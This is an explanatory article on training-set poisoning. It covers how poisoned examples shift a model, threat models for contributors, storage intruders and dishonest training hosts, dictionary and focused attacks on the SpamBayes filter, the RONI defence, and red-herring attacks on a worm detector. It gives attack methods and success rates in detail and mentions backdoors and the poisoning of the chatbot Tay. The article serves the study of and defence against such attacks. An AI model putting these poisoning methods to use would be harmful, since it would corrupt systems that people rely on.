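# Training-set poisoning, and why verified data and enclaves were expected to stop it

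## How training data determines a model

Training-set poisoning, or data poisoning, is an attack on a machine-learning model through the examples it learns from. A programmer writing a spam filter by hand lists the rules for telling spam from other mail. For a machine-learning filter, a training program instead works out the rule from a *training set*, a large collection of emails that people have already marked as spam or not spam. Anyone who can add, change or remove some of those emails can therefore influence the rule. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025), writing with five other agencies, said that models "learn their decision logic from data", so tampering with the data can change that logic.

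Researchers first studied poisoning attacks on spam filters and other security tools, and later on image classifiers and language models. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than 100 papers on these attacks, spanning fifteen years. Security researchers expected two protections, used together, to defeat poisoning. Cryptographic checks can show that the training set is the one a trusted party approved. An enclave, a region of a computer that the hardware shields from the machine's operator, can protect the training run from that operator. Understanding why researchers expected this to work, and under what conditions, requires knowing what goes into a trained model.

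### Training as a function

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes a supervised learning algorithm as a function that takes in a dataset and returns another function, the trained model. "Supervised" means that each example pairs an input with the answer the model should give for it, its *label*: an email with "spam", a photograph with "cat". The dataset is not the only thing that goes in, though. A fuller version is

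$$\text{model} = \text{Train}(\text{data},\ \text{code},\ \text{settings},\ \text{random seed},\ \text{order of examples})$$

Training produces a set of numbers, the model's *parameters* or *weights*. A model may have two of them or many billions. The code fixes the model's general form and the procedure for adjusting the weights. The settings, called hyperparameters, include how long to train and how large each adjustment should be. The random seed is the number from which a computer derives its supposedly random draws, including the weights' starting values. Programs often derive the order of the examples from a seed too, but order has its own place in the formula because the same examples in a different order generally produce a somewhat different model.

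Poisoning changes the training data. In the notation of Cinà and colleagues, the victim trains on $D' = D \cup D_p$, where $D$ is the set of clean examples and $D_p$ is the set of the attacker's examples. The rest of the training run can be exactly as its owner intended.

In principle, fixing all five arguments fixes the model. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020) treats each training step as a function that takes the current weights and a handful of examples and returns new weights. The starting network and the list of examples used at each step then completely determine the final network. *Game of Threads* (Sanchez Vicarte, Schreiber and colleagues, 2020) likewise calls the standard training algorithm a deterministic function of its inputs.

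On real hardware, chips that do many sums in parallel may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which changes the rounding in the last digits. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) therefore includes a term for hardware noise in its formal description. It also states that no two runs return exactly the same weights, which is probably too strong as a universal claim. The *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) says that its software reproduces data and targets exactly from the same seeds but may not reproduce every weight, because it does not force deterministic GPU kernels (the small programs that run on a graphics chip). This suggests that at least part of the noise results from a choice that people usually make for speed.

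Differences in the last digits can grow, because each step starts from the weights that the previous step left. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) cites earlier work in which a small amount of instability was enough to produce most of the run-to-run variation in a model's final loss, a measure of error defined in the next part. That variation is ordinarily modest. The experimenters trained a 300-million-parameter language model five times under each of three conditions. The standard deviation of the final loss was about 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both varied. Five runs are too few to rank these figures reliably, but either source of chance alone evidently produces most of the variation. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared fifty runs, ten at each of five model sizes from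 14 million to 410 million parameters. Training mostly followed the same course whatever the seed, with a few outlier runs. Nobody picked the seeds or data orders in either experiment for their effect, so the results measure chance variation and set no limit on what a deliberate choice could do.

### Loss, gradient and the training step

To improve a model, the training code measures how wrong it is using the *loss*, a number that is small when the model's output is close to the label and large when it is far off. A common choice for numerical predictions is the squared error, $\tfrac{1}{2}(\hat{y} - y)^2$, where $\hat{y}$ is the model's prediction and $y$ is the label. The loss on a whole dataset is the average over its examples. *Dive into Deep Learning* explains that training treats the dataset as a constant and the loss as a function of the parameters alone. A poisoning attacker instead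 treats the data as a variable.

The *gradient* of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each parameter. Each slope gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. Moving every parameter a little way against its slope therefore lowers the loss, provided the step is small enough. To do this with the exact average over millions of examples would mean going through all of them before making a single correction. *Stochastic gradient descent*, or SGD, makes do with an estimate. At each step it takes a small random batch of examples, the *minibatch*, and applies the update

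$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{B} \sum_{i=1}^{B} \nabla_\theta\, \text{loss}(\theta_{\text{old}}, x_i, y_i)$$

The new parameters are the old parameters minus the learning rate times the average gradient over the batch. $\theta$ is the parameters, $B$ is the number of examples in the batch, and $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the input and label of one example. The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ means "gradient with respect to the parameters". The *learning rate* $\eta$ is a small positive number that sets the length of the step. The textbook suggests starting with batches of 32 to 256 examples.

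One complete pass through the training set is an *epoch*. With 50,000 examples and batches of 100, an epoch takes 500 steps, and a run usually lasts many epochs. In the procedure Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues describe, the program shuffles the training set at the start of each epoch, divides it into batches and trains on each in turn. It also divides the learning rate by ten at regular intervals, so that later steps are smaller.

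In the update formula, a training example affects the model only through its own gradient, at the steps whose batch contains it, with a weight of $\eta / B$. An example that the model already fits well has a gradient near zero and changes almost nothing, while one that the model gets badly wrong can outweigh many others in its batch. *Dive into Deep Learning* warns that squared error penalises large mistakes so heavily that it can become excessively sensitive to anomalous data. The textbook is describing accidental anomalies, such as faulty measurements, but an attacker can also create them deliberately.

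A model can have a low loss on its training set and still perform poorly on other data, because it can memorise the training examples. Developers therefore keep some examples out of training as a *test set* and report the *test error*, the share of these examples that the trained model gets wrong.

### A worked example

Suppose a classifier sorts points on a line into a lower class and an upper class. Training computes the mean position of each class and puts a threshold midway between the two means. The classifier assigns points above the threshold to the upper class and points below it to the lower class. The training set has 100 lower-class points at −1 and 100 upper-class points at +1. The means are −1 and +1, so the threshold is 0.

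An attacker now adds ten points at +10 and labels them, falsely, as lower class. The lower class has 110 points, and its mean becomes

$$\frac{100 \times (-1) + 10 \times 10}{110} = 0$$

The upper mean is still +1, so the threshold moves to 0.5. The classifier now mislabels every new point between 0 and 0.5, even though the attacker controls less than 5% of the training set and has not changed any of the original points.

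SGD gives the same result, because the mean of a set of points is the number $m$ with the lowest average squared error to them. For a single point at $x$, the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(m - x)^2$ and the gradient is $m - x$. If $m$ starts at the clean answer, −1, the 100 genuine points have gradient zero and each false point has gradient −11. The average over all 110 points is −1, so with a learning rate of 0.1 and the whole class as one batch, the first step moves $m$ from −1 to −0.9. Further steps bring it ever closer to 0. At 0, the 100 genuine points have gradient +1 each, and the ten false points, which are ten times as far away, have gradient −10 each, so the two sums cancel.

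Varying the number and position of the false points gives quite different results:

| False points, labelled lower class | Share of training set | Lower-class mean | Threshold | Original points now on the wrong side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | −1 | 0 | 0 of 200 |
| 10 at +10 | 4.8% | 0 | 0.5 | 0 of 200 |
| 25 at +10 | 11.1% | 1.2 | 1.1 | 100 of 200 |
| 1 at +302 | 0.5% | 2 | 1.5 | 100 of 200 |

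The single point in the last row does more damage than the ten in the second, so the attacker's share of the data is a poor guide to the harm unless something also limits what the examples can contain. In the second row, the poisoned classifier misclassifies only points between 0 and 0.5. A test set that resembles the original data, with all its points at −1 and +1, would therefore show a test error of zero, the same as for the clean classifier.

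A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging, would help here. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes an early example from the geometry book of Jacob Köbel (1460–1533). To find the length of a foot, one averaged the feet of 16 men as they left church, and a later refinement excluded the men with the shortest and longest feet. Dropping the ten highest and ten lowest points of the poisoned lower class would leave 90 points at −1 and return the threshold to 0. But this depends on someone guessing how many false points to expect, and on those points having extreme values.

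Neither the cause nor the effect is so easy to see in a large neural network. Berghoff points out that one generally cannot work back from the final weights to what happened during training, and that tests after training are very unlikely to reveal specially crafted poison because there are so many possible inputs. This is a good reason to control what goes into training. Cryptography has long had tools for showing that a file is the right one.

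### What a hash and a signature establish

A *cryptographic hash* is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any length into 256 bits, and changing one label among a million emails is practically certain to change the result. Someone who has the hash of the approved training set can check a copy by hashing it and comparing the two results. The check works only if nobody can feasibly construct a different dataset with the same hash. It should also be infeasible to find *any* two datasets that share a hash, which is known as a collision. Otherwise an attacker could prepare clean and poisoned versions together, get the clean one approved, and swap in the poisoned one later. Whether finding a collision is feasible depends on the function and can change over time. Two older functions, MD5 and SHA-1, were once standard, but researchers have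 since found collisions for both. *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that practical collisions for SHA-256 exist only for a version cut from 64 steps to 31. For large datasets, engineers arrange many hashes into a hash tree, which lets them check individual records.

A hash does not identify who approved the data, and an attacker who can replace a dataset on a server can often replace the hash published beside it. A *digital signature* addresses both problems. The approver uses a secret key to compute a signature from the data, or in practice from its hash. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly produce a valid one without the secret key. According to *Digital Signatures*, a web page from the US standards institute NIST, a signature gives assurance that the claimed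 signatory signed the information and that nobody has modified it since. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* adds that the recipient can use the signature as evidence to a third party, so the signatory cannot easily deny having signed. These assurances depend on the public key belonging to the approver and on the approver having kept the other key secret.

A signature can also become less secure over time as the mathematics behind it weakens. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their researchers had found weaknesses in cryptography used on the internet, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026). The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which include two signature standards from August 2024 designed to withstand quantum computers. The 2025 guidance from the NSA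 and its partners had already recommended quantum-resistant signatures for training data.

Even if the hash function is sound and the key is safe, the two checks establish only who approved the data and that it hasn't changed since. They don't establish that the data is true or harmless, and Berghoff says explicitly that someone still has to examine the data itself for manipulation. In the worked example, if an attacker adds the ten false points after the approver has signed the original 200, the file will fail the check. If the ten points were already in the file when the approver signed it, the hash will match, the signature will be valid, and the threshold will be 0.5.

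## What a poisoning attacker wants, knows and controls

The attacker's identity and access determine whether the ten false points get into the file before or after the approver signs it. Security researchers use a *threat model* to set out their assumptions about who might attack a system, what those attackers want and what they can do. A claim that a method prevents poisoning means little without one, because a measure that stops an intruder on a server may not stop a spammer.

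### Three axes for sorting attacks

*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) sorts attacks on learning systems along three axes, extending a scheme that Barreno and others published in 2006.

The *influence* axis concerns what the attacker can affect. A *causative* attack influences the training data, so every poisoning attack is causative. An *exploratory* attack leaves training alone and exploits mistakes the model already makes, as when a spammer swaps common spam words for rarer synonyms until a message gets through.

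The *security violation* axis describes the kind of error the attacker causes. In an *integrity* attack, harmful input passes as harmless, as when a virus gets past a scanner. In an *availability* attack, the system rejects legitimate input. For example, a merchant might want a security system to block customers from reaching a competitor's web shop.

The *specificity* axis runs from *targeted* attacks, which aim at one input, to *indiscriminate* attacks, which aim at a broad class of inputs. An attacker who wants a filter to block all mail from one company is somewhere in the middle.

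The axes are independent, so they give eight combinations. Barreno and colleagues illustrate them with a spam filter:

| Type of attack | What the attacker does | Targeted version | Indiscriminate version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causative, integrity | Sends harmless emails containing the words of a future spam message, so that the filter learns to accept them | Gets one particular spam message through | Gets any one of many variants through |
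| Causative, availability | Sends spam that also contains ordinary words, so that the filter learns to distrust them | Blocks one particular message | Blocks much of the victim's normal mail |
| Exploratory, integrity | Disguises spam until the filter accepts it | Gets one chosen spam message through | Looks for any spam that gets through |
| Exploratory, availability | Sends spam with the victim's address as the false sender, so that bounces and complaints come back to the victim | Floods one inbox | Floods any of several inboxes |

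The causative integrity attack is easiest to see with a spam filter that checks which words a message contains but not their order. This filter can't distinguish the sales pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" from the harmless "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" If it trains on the second message as legitimate mail, it becomes more likely to accept the first. The attacker must ensure that the filter retrains before the spam campaign begins. Words that strongly indicate spam, such as "Viagra", are harder to make acceptable.

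Barreno and colleagues also describe an attack as a game. The defender moves first, by choosing a learning algorithm $H$. A poisoning attacker then chooses how to influence the training data $X$, and possibly also the inputs $E$ that the trained model will face. Training produces a classifier $f = H(X)$, and the outcome of the game is

$$\text{cost to the defender} = \sum_{(x,y)\in E} C(x, f(x), y)$$

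Here $C$ is the cost of giving the answer $f(x)$ to an input $x$ whose true label is $y$. It reflects the attacker's aims. In an integrity attack, the high costs are on harmful inputs that get through, and in a targeted attack, they are on a small number of inputs. An exploratory attacker can affect only $E$.

### What the attacker can do to the data

The axes describe what an attacker is trying to do, but say little about whether the attack is feasible. That depends partly on the poisoning rate. Barreno and colleagues cite a theorem that Kearns and Li published in 1993 about attackers who can write their examples however they like. If a learner has to get its error rate down to $\varepsilon$, such an attacker can in general prevent this by controlling a share

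$$\beta \ge \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

of the training examples. For an error rate of 5%, the share is about 4.8%, which happens to be the share of the ten false points in the worked example. This is a worst-case result, and it does not mean that anyone with 4.8% of the data can defeat any particular filter.

The survey by Cinà and colleagues classes any poisoning rate up to 10% as small, but the amount of data that represents depends on the size of the dataset. Ten per cent of a mailbox with 5,000 emails is 500 emails, which a spammer can send at almost no cost. The current edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025) cites an estimate that a large language model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text. Ten per cent of that is more than a trillion tokens.

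Attackers also differ in whether they can set labels. In the worked example, an honest labeller would have put the ten false points in the upper class, raising the upper mean from 1 to about 1.82 and moving the threshold to 0.41 instead of 0.5. The attack would therefore have been only slightly weaker without control of the labels. Researchers call attacks that work with correct labels *clean-label* attacks.

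An attacker who doesn't directly control the labels may still be able to predict or influence them. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) argue in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that it is hard to trick people into marking spam as legitimate mail, but easier to trick them into marking an odd, scrambled message as spam. They therefore thought it unrealistic to attack a personal spam filter with integrity attacks that rely on spam being labelled legitimate, and designed availability attacks instead.

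In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) measured how often an attacker gets the label they want from a labeller they don't control. They took benign Android apps, gave each one ten features of a malicious app, such as permissions it requests, and submitted the results to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs. Of the 11,847 modified apps whose originals VirusTotal still considered benign, 10,536 (89%) kept the benign label.

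Attackers also differ in whether they can add, alter or delete examples. Huang and colleagues distinguish two models. Under the *insertion* model, the attacker can add a limited number of examples and write them however they like, as a spammer does. Under the *alteration* model, the attacker can change any or all of the examples, but only to a limited degree. The alteration model suits an attack on a detector that learns what normal network traffic looks like. Each training example is the traffic in one period, so the attacker cannot add examples but can send extra traffic during existing periods.

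Suciu and colleagues studied a similar case, a system that uses Twitter posts and entries in public vulnerability databases to predict which software vulnerabilities attackers will exploit. The poisoning attacker could not add vulnerabilities to the databases, but could post tweets that changed some features of existing ones. The attack succeeded only 6% of the time, which the researchers attribute to features from other sources that the attacker could not change.

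Deletion gets much less attention. NIST defines control of training data as inserting or modifying examples and does not mention removing them. But deletion can be effective and hard to notice. Suppose the lower class in the worked example had 50 points at −1.5 and 50 at −0.5, so its mean was still −1. Deleting the 50 points at −1.5 would raise the mean to −0.5 and move the threshold from 0 to 0.25. Every remaining example would be genuine and correctly labeled, so inspecting them one at a time would reveal nothing wrong.

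### What the attacker knows

Security researchers usually assume a well-informed attacker. Huang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm and often something about the training data. They follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system's security should not depend on unrealistic expectations of secrecy. But they warn that assuming the attacker knows everything may be too pessimistic, because such an attacker can reconstruct the classifier exactly and design the best possible attack on it.

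NIST calls an attack *white-box* if the attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data, the model's architecture and its hyperparameters. A *black-box* attacker knows little or nothing beyond what they can learn by querying the model. *Grey-box* attacks fall in between. An attacker with partial knowledge typically trains a substitute model on similar data, designs the poison against it, and hopes the poison also works on the real model. Some attacks also require the attacker to know in advance which input the model is meant to get wrong. Cinà and colleagues say earlier work had not made this requirement explicit.

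Suciu and colleagues developed the FAIL framework to give a more precise description of attackers with partial knowledge and control. The name stands for features (the properties of an input that the model uses), algorithms, instances (training examples) and leverage. The first three dimensions describe what the attacker knows, and leverage describes what the attacker controls. The framework treats the number of poisoned examples as a separate limit on the attacker.

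To test the framework, they used a targeted clean-label attack of their own, StingRay. In the Android version, the attacker wants a malware detector to accept one particular malicious app. StingRay takes benign apps that resemble it, adds some of its features to them, and puts them into the training set, so that the detector learns to associate those features with benign apps. The attacker could add at most 425 apps, about 0.5% of the training set. With full knowledge and control, the attack succeeded half the time. Restricting the attacker reduced its success:

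| FAIL dimension | Question | Restriction in the Android test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | Full knowledge and control | 50% |
| Features | Which features does the attacker know? | Knows 60% of them | 12% |
| Algorithms | Does the attacker know how the model learns? | Uses a different training algorithm for the substitute | 33% |
| Instances | Which training examples does the attacker have? | Has a tenth of them | 27% |
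| Leverage | Which features can the attacker change? | Can change about 40% of them | 32% |

The attacker who knew 60% of the features would also have been badly misled, because the attack seemed to work 77% of the time on the substitute model. Suciu and colleagues conclude that keeping features secret is a promising defence for this kind of detector.

The results for an image classifier were quite different. An attacker who did not know two-thirds of each image's pixels succeeded 71% of the time, about the same as the 70% for an attacker with full knowledge. Restricting which pixels the attacker could change did not help either, and in one test success rose to 78%. Relying on an attacker's ignorance without testing the particular system would therefore be unwise.

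Even the attacker with full knowledge could not predict the outcome exactly. The attack on the image classifier succeeded 78% of the time on the attacker's copy of the model and 70% on the victim's. Suciu and colleagues traced the difference to the software, which did not always process the examples in the same order. That order is one of the five inputs to training, and changing it was enough to make some attacks fail.

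The NIST taxonomy combines these ideas with a broader view of what an attacker might control. It lists six capabilities for attacks on predictive models such as classifiers. Four are control of the training data, the model's parameters, the test-time inputs and the source code. The fifth is the ability to query the model, and the sixth, "label limit", records whether the attacker can set labels. Source code includes the random number generator and any third-party libraries, and FAIL covers neither.

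NIST also uses some of Barreno and colleagues' terms differently. It associates availability with general damage to a model and integrity with particular errors. Making a filter block one message from a competitor is a targeted availability attack in the older scheme, but NIST would class it as targeted poisoning, which is an integrity violation. Both NIST and Huang and colleagues add privacy violations, in which the attacker extracts confidential information. For generative models, NIST adds the aim of getting around the developer's restrictions on a model's use.

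### Before approval or after it

None of these schemes separates attacks that change the data before it is approved from attacks that change it afterward. For hashes and signatures, this distinction matters most.

A *contributor* gets poison into a dataset through a channel that its owner already accepts, before anyone approves the dataset. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a supplier's competitor floods a company with spam containing the supplier's name. The company's spam filter learns to treat the name as a sign of spam, so the company stops seeing the supplier's promotional emails. The competitor does not break into anything, and the labels are correct because the messages really are spam. A signature on the training set would cover the competitor's emails too.

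A *host* controls the machine on which training runs and can change the data after approval. Outsourced training creates this risk. A company without enough computing power sends a cloud service its approved training set and a description of the model it wants, including the architecture, the hyperparameters and when to stop, but keeps a test set private. A dishonest provider, or someone who intercepts the exchange, changes some of the examples, trains on the altered set and returns the model. The company finds the model accurate enough on its private test set and puts it to use. As Cinà and colleagues point out in their survey, the company never learns which data the provider used.

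The customer tests the model, so the host has to keep the model's accuracy high. This rules out most indiscriminate attacks but not a backdoor, which has no effect until an input contains the attacker's trigger.

Someone who breaks into the storage where the approved dataset sits can also change it after approval, but need not have any control over the training machine. Without special protections, the three kinds of attacker compare as follows:

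| | Contributor | Intruder in storage | Host |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the data changes | Before approval | After approval | After approval, even during training |
| Can alter or delete other people's examples | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Can set labels | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
| Can change the code, settings, seed or order | No | Only if they are in the same storage | Yes |
| Does checking the approved hash reveal the change? | No, the hash covers the poison | Yes, if the trainer checks the copy it uses | Only if the host cannot interfere with the check |

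The last entry is the reason for combining verified data with an enclave. A host who controls the operating system could give the approved file to the checking program and a different one to the training program.

Some attacks combine features of more than one column. The publisher of a web dataset may distribute a list of addresses instead of the pages themselves, which each user then downloads. NIST describes how an attacker could buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. The poison arrives through an ordinary web page, like a contributor's, but it appears after the publisher has compiled the list. Users can detect the change by checking the new content against hashes of the original, but only if the publisher supplied those hashes with the addresses.

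Most published attacks assume that the attacker is an outside contributor of data. The survey by Cinà and colleagues lists around 45 attacks on image classifiers. All the indiscriminate and targeted attacks assume that the victim runs the training but uses data from outside sources, while some of the backdoor attacks assume that the victim outsources the training. Huang and colleagues left attacks by insiders to future work. The real incidents that NIST lists also involved contributors: users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce offensive messages in 2016, spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's filter, and someone submitted altered ransomware samples to VirusTotal.

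However, researchers often assume that these contributors have powers a real one would seldom have, such as full knowledge of the training set or the ability to change its labels. Cinà and colleagues note in their shorter article that one clean-label attack, by Feng and co-workers, requires control of the entire training set, so a host could carry it out but a spammer or the owner of a few web pages could not.

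## Poisoning spam filters and worm detectors

The first practical poisoning attacks targeted spam filters and worm detectors that regularly retrain on incoming email or network traffic, so the attacker only had to send the right messages. All the attackers in this section are contributors, so signing the collected data would not have stopped them.

People who worked on spam filters had already suspected the problem. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) examined claims that spammers could poison statistical filters by padding their spam with ordinary words. The email security company Postini claimed that the padding could get spam through, and that when users corrected the mistake, the filter would start to treat the ordinary words as signs of spam and block legitimate mail. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008)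 studied an attack intended to block legitimate mail and measured how well it worked.

### How SpamBayes scores an email

Their victim was SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads. It splits each email into tokens, which are mostly words, and gives each token $w$ a spam score:

$$P_S(w) = \frac{N_S(w)/N_S}{N_S(w)/N_S + N_H(w)/N_H}$$

$N_S$ and $N_H$ are the numbers of spam and legitimate emails in the training set, and $N_S(w)$ and $N_H(w)$ are the numbers of each that contain the token $w$. The score is near 1 for tokens that occur almost only in spam and near 0 for tokens that occur almost only in legitimate mail.

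Suppose the training set has 5,000 emails of each kind, and a word occurs in 50 legitimate emails and one spam email. Its score is

$$\frac{1/5000}{1/5000 + 50/5000} \approx 0.02$$

An attacker then sends 100 spam emails containing the word, and SpamBayes retrains on them. There are now 5,100 spam emails, of which 101 contain the word, so the score becomes

$$\frac{101/5100}{101/5100 + 50/5000} \approx 0.66$$

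The attacker's emails make up about 1% of the training set, but they outnumber the 50 legitimate emails that contain this word by two to one. The same 100 emails have a larger effect on rarer words and hardly any on very common ones:

| Legitimate emails with the word | Spam emails with the word | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.66 |
| 2,500 | 250 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

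SpamBayes doesn't use these raw scores directly. It first pulls each one towards a default value, to avoid drawing strong conclusions from a word it has seen only once or twice:

$$f(w) = \frac{s}{s + N(w)}\, x + \frac{N(w)}{s + N(w)}\, P_S(w)$$

Here $N(w)$ is the number of training emails that contain the token, $x$ is the default score, and $s$ sets the weight of the default. For a token in 51 emails, a small $s$ makes little difference.

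To score a whole email $E$, SpamBayes takes up to 150 tokens with the most extreme scores, ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6, and combines them by a method that the statistician Ronald Fisher devised for pooling independent significance tests:

$$I(E) = \frac{1 + H(E) - S(E)}{2}, \qquad H(E) = 1 - \chi^2_{2n}\Big(-2\sum_{w} \log f(w)\Big)$$

$\chi^2_{2n}$ is the cumulative distribution function of the chi-square distribution with $2n$ degrees of freedom, where $n$ is the number of tokens used. $S(E)$ has the same form as $H(E)$, with $1 - f(w)$ in place of $f(w)$. High token scores bring $H$ close to 1 and $S$ close to 0, so $I$ is close to 1. Low token scores bring $I$ close to 0, and strong evidence in both directions brings it close to 0.5. By default, SpamBayes labels an email legitimate if $I$ is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" in between.

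A legitimate email with ten usable words, all like the one in the worked example, has a score of practically 0 before the attack. The score rises to about 0.82 after 100 attack emails, which makes the email "unsure", and to about 0.98 after 200, which makes it spam. These scores ignore the adjustment towards the default.

### The dictionary attack

Nelson and colleagues assumed that the attacker could write the body of an email but not freely choose its headers, and that the victim would always train on the attack emails as spam. The labels are therefore correct, and the victim would assign the same ones if they sorted the training set by hand.

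Under these rules, adding a word to an attack email raises that word's score and never lowers the spam score of a future email that contains it. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail should therefore include as many words as possible. This indiscriminate attack, called the *dictionary attack*, is meant to block so much legitimate mail that the victim turns the filter off and sees the spam again.

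The experimenters tried three word lists. One was an English dictionary of 98,568 words from the spelling checker Aspell. Another contained the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of posts from Usenet, an early system of discussion groups. The last was an idealised list of every possible word, which no real attacker could send but shows the limit of the method. The emails came from a public collection of 92,189 messages based on the mail of the energy company Enron. With 10,000 emails in the training set, half of them spam, 101 attack emails were enough to make the filter practically useless. The Usenet list caused SpamBayes to misclassify 36% of legitimate email. It did more damage than the Aspell list because it included slang and common misspellings, which people use in emails but dictionaries leave out.

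Barreno and colleagues later repeated the attacks on smaller training sets of about 1,000 emails, again with 1% of them from the attacker. This is how SpamBayes then classified legitimate email:

| Word list | Legitimate | Unsure | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Aspell | 66% | 23% | 12% |
| Usenet | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Every possible word | 4.6% | 12% | 83% |

The attack is less subtle than the 1% figure suggests, because each attack email is enormous. Nelson and colleagues calculated that 204 Usenet attack emails, 2% of the messages, contained 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original emails combined. This means the attacker had written about 86% of the text in the training set. Limiting the size of training emails would be an obvious precaution. The researchers thought an attacker could adapt to such checks, but didn't test this.

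### The focused attack

An attacker who knows something about a particular future email can send much shorter messages, in what Nelson and colleagues called a *focused attack*. In their example, a contractor wants to stop a customer from receiving a rival's bid, so the contractor sends the customer spam containing the names of the rival company, its products and its employees. Once SpamBayes has trained on this spam, it is more likely to block the bid. Because the attack is targeted, the rest of the customer's mail can arrive as usual, and the customer has little reason to suspect anything.

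The attacker does not have to guess every word, because a correct guess raises a word's score far more than a miss lowers it. In the worked example, the score of a word that the attacker leaves out falls only from 0.0196 to 0.0192 after 100 attack emails, because the total number of spam emails rises slightly.

To test this, the experimenters chose 20 random legitimate emails as targets and sent 300 attack emails to an inbox of 5,000. (The paper gives this as 16% of the inbox, but it is 6%.) When the attacker guessed 30% of a target's words, the attack changed the classification of 60% of the targets. When the attacker guessed half the words but sent only 100 attack emails, the attack succeeded 32% of the time. Nelson and colleagues report that a well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox 90% of the time. Twenty targets are too few for these percentages to be precise, but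 they clearly show that knowing more words helps the attacker.

### Reject On Negative Impact

The same researchers proposed a defence, *Reject On Negative Impact* (RONI), which tests each new email before adding it to the training set. The defender takes a small sample of existing emails and trains two filters, one on the sample alone and one on the sample plus the new email. Both filters then classify a separate set of labelled emails. The defender repeats this with several samples and rejects the new email if adding it makes the results significantly worse.

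In the first experiment, each sample had 20 training emails and 50 test emails. Adding a dictionary attack email reduced the number of legitimate emails the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while adding ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A cut-off between these values caught every dictionary attack email and rejected none of the 120 ordinary spam emails. On the SpamBayes mailing list, Justin Mason suggested that RONI might be worth implementing against the less targeted attack. Van Gasse (2008), in *interesting paper*, replied that training a filter by hand already involved something similar, "just intuitively".

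Barreno and colleagues tested RONI more thoroughly, with 100 training emails and 100 test emails in each sample. It again caught every dictionary attack email, but it wrongly rejected 2.8% of legitimate emails and 3.1% of ordinary spam. Trained without these emails, the filter recognised 95% of legitimate mail instead of 97%, but 87% of spam instead of 80%, perhaps because some non-attack emails are confusing examples to learn from.

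RONI did much worse against focused attacks. It removed 7% of the attack emails when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker knew them all. Most of the targets still failed to arrive as legitimate mail:

| Share of the target's words guessed | Targets classified as legitimate, without RONI | With RONI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% |
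| 50% | 5.8% | 19% |
| 90% | 0% | 20% |
| 100% | 0% | 21% |

Focused attacks get past RONI because it measures harm to emails the defender already has, and a focused attack harms one that has not arrived yet. The ten false points in the threshold example at the start would also get past it, because adding any one of them to the original 200 points moves the threshold only from 0 to about 0.05 and leaves every original point on the correct side.

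RONI also made training about a hundred times slower in these experiments because it trains several filters for every new email, although the code was not optimised. It may reject the first examples of a new kind of spam, since these can look more like legitimate mail than like older spam.

Nelson and colleagues also tried a defence that needs less computation, which resets the two cut-offs for $I$ after each round of training. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so new cut-offs might still separate them. The defence kept legitimate emails out of the spam folder, but SpamBayes labelled almost all spam "unsure", even when the attacker had sent only 1% of the emails.

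### Misleading worm detectors

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer over a network, usually by exploiting a flaw in their software. In 2005, James Newsome, Brad Karp and Dawn Song introduced Polygraph, a system that learns to recognise new worms. It compares a pool of suspicious network traffic with a pool of innocuous traffic and produces a *signature*, a pattern that a firewall can use to block the worm. Some worms change most of their bytes with every copy, but a few bytes usually have to stay the same for the worm to exploit the flaw, and Polygraph looks for these.

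A year later, Newsome, Karp and Song (2006), in *Paragraph*, showed how to defeat their own system, Polygraph, using only genuine, correctly labelled worm samples. The simplest kind of Polygraph signature consists of every byte string that all the suspicious samples share, and it blocks only traffic that contains all of those strings. In their *red herring attack*, the worm's author adds strings that the worm does not need. These end up in the signature, and later copies of the worm evade it by leaving some of them out.

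In one version, each copy of the worm includes each of $\alpha$ unnecessary strings with probability $p$. After Polygraph has collected $s$ samples, an average of $\alpha p^s$ of these strings will have appeared in every sample by chance. A new copy matches the signature only if it contains all of them, so the expected share of copies that get through is

$$F(s) = 1 - p^{\,\alpha p^s}$$

With 400 unnecessary strings and $p = 0.995$, about 242 of the strings are still in the signature after 100 samples, and 70% of new copies get through. After 500 samples, 15% still get through.

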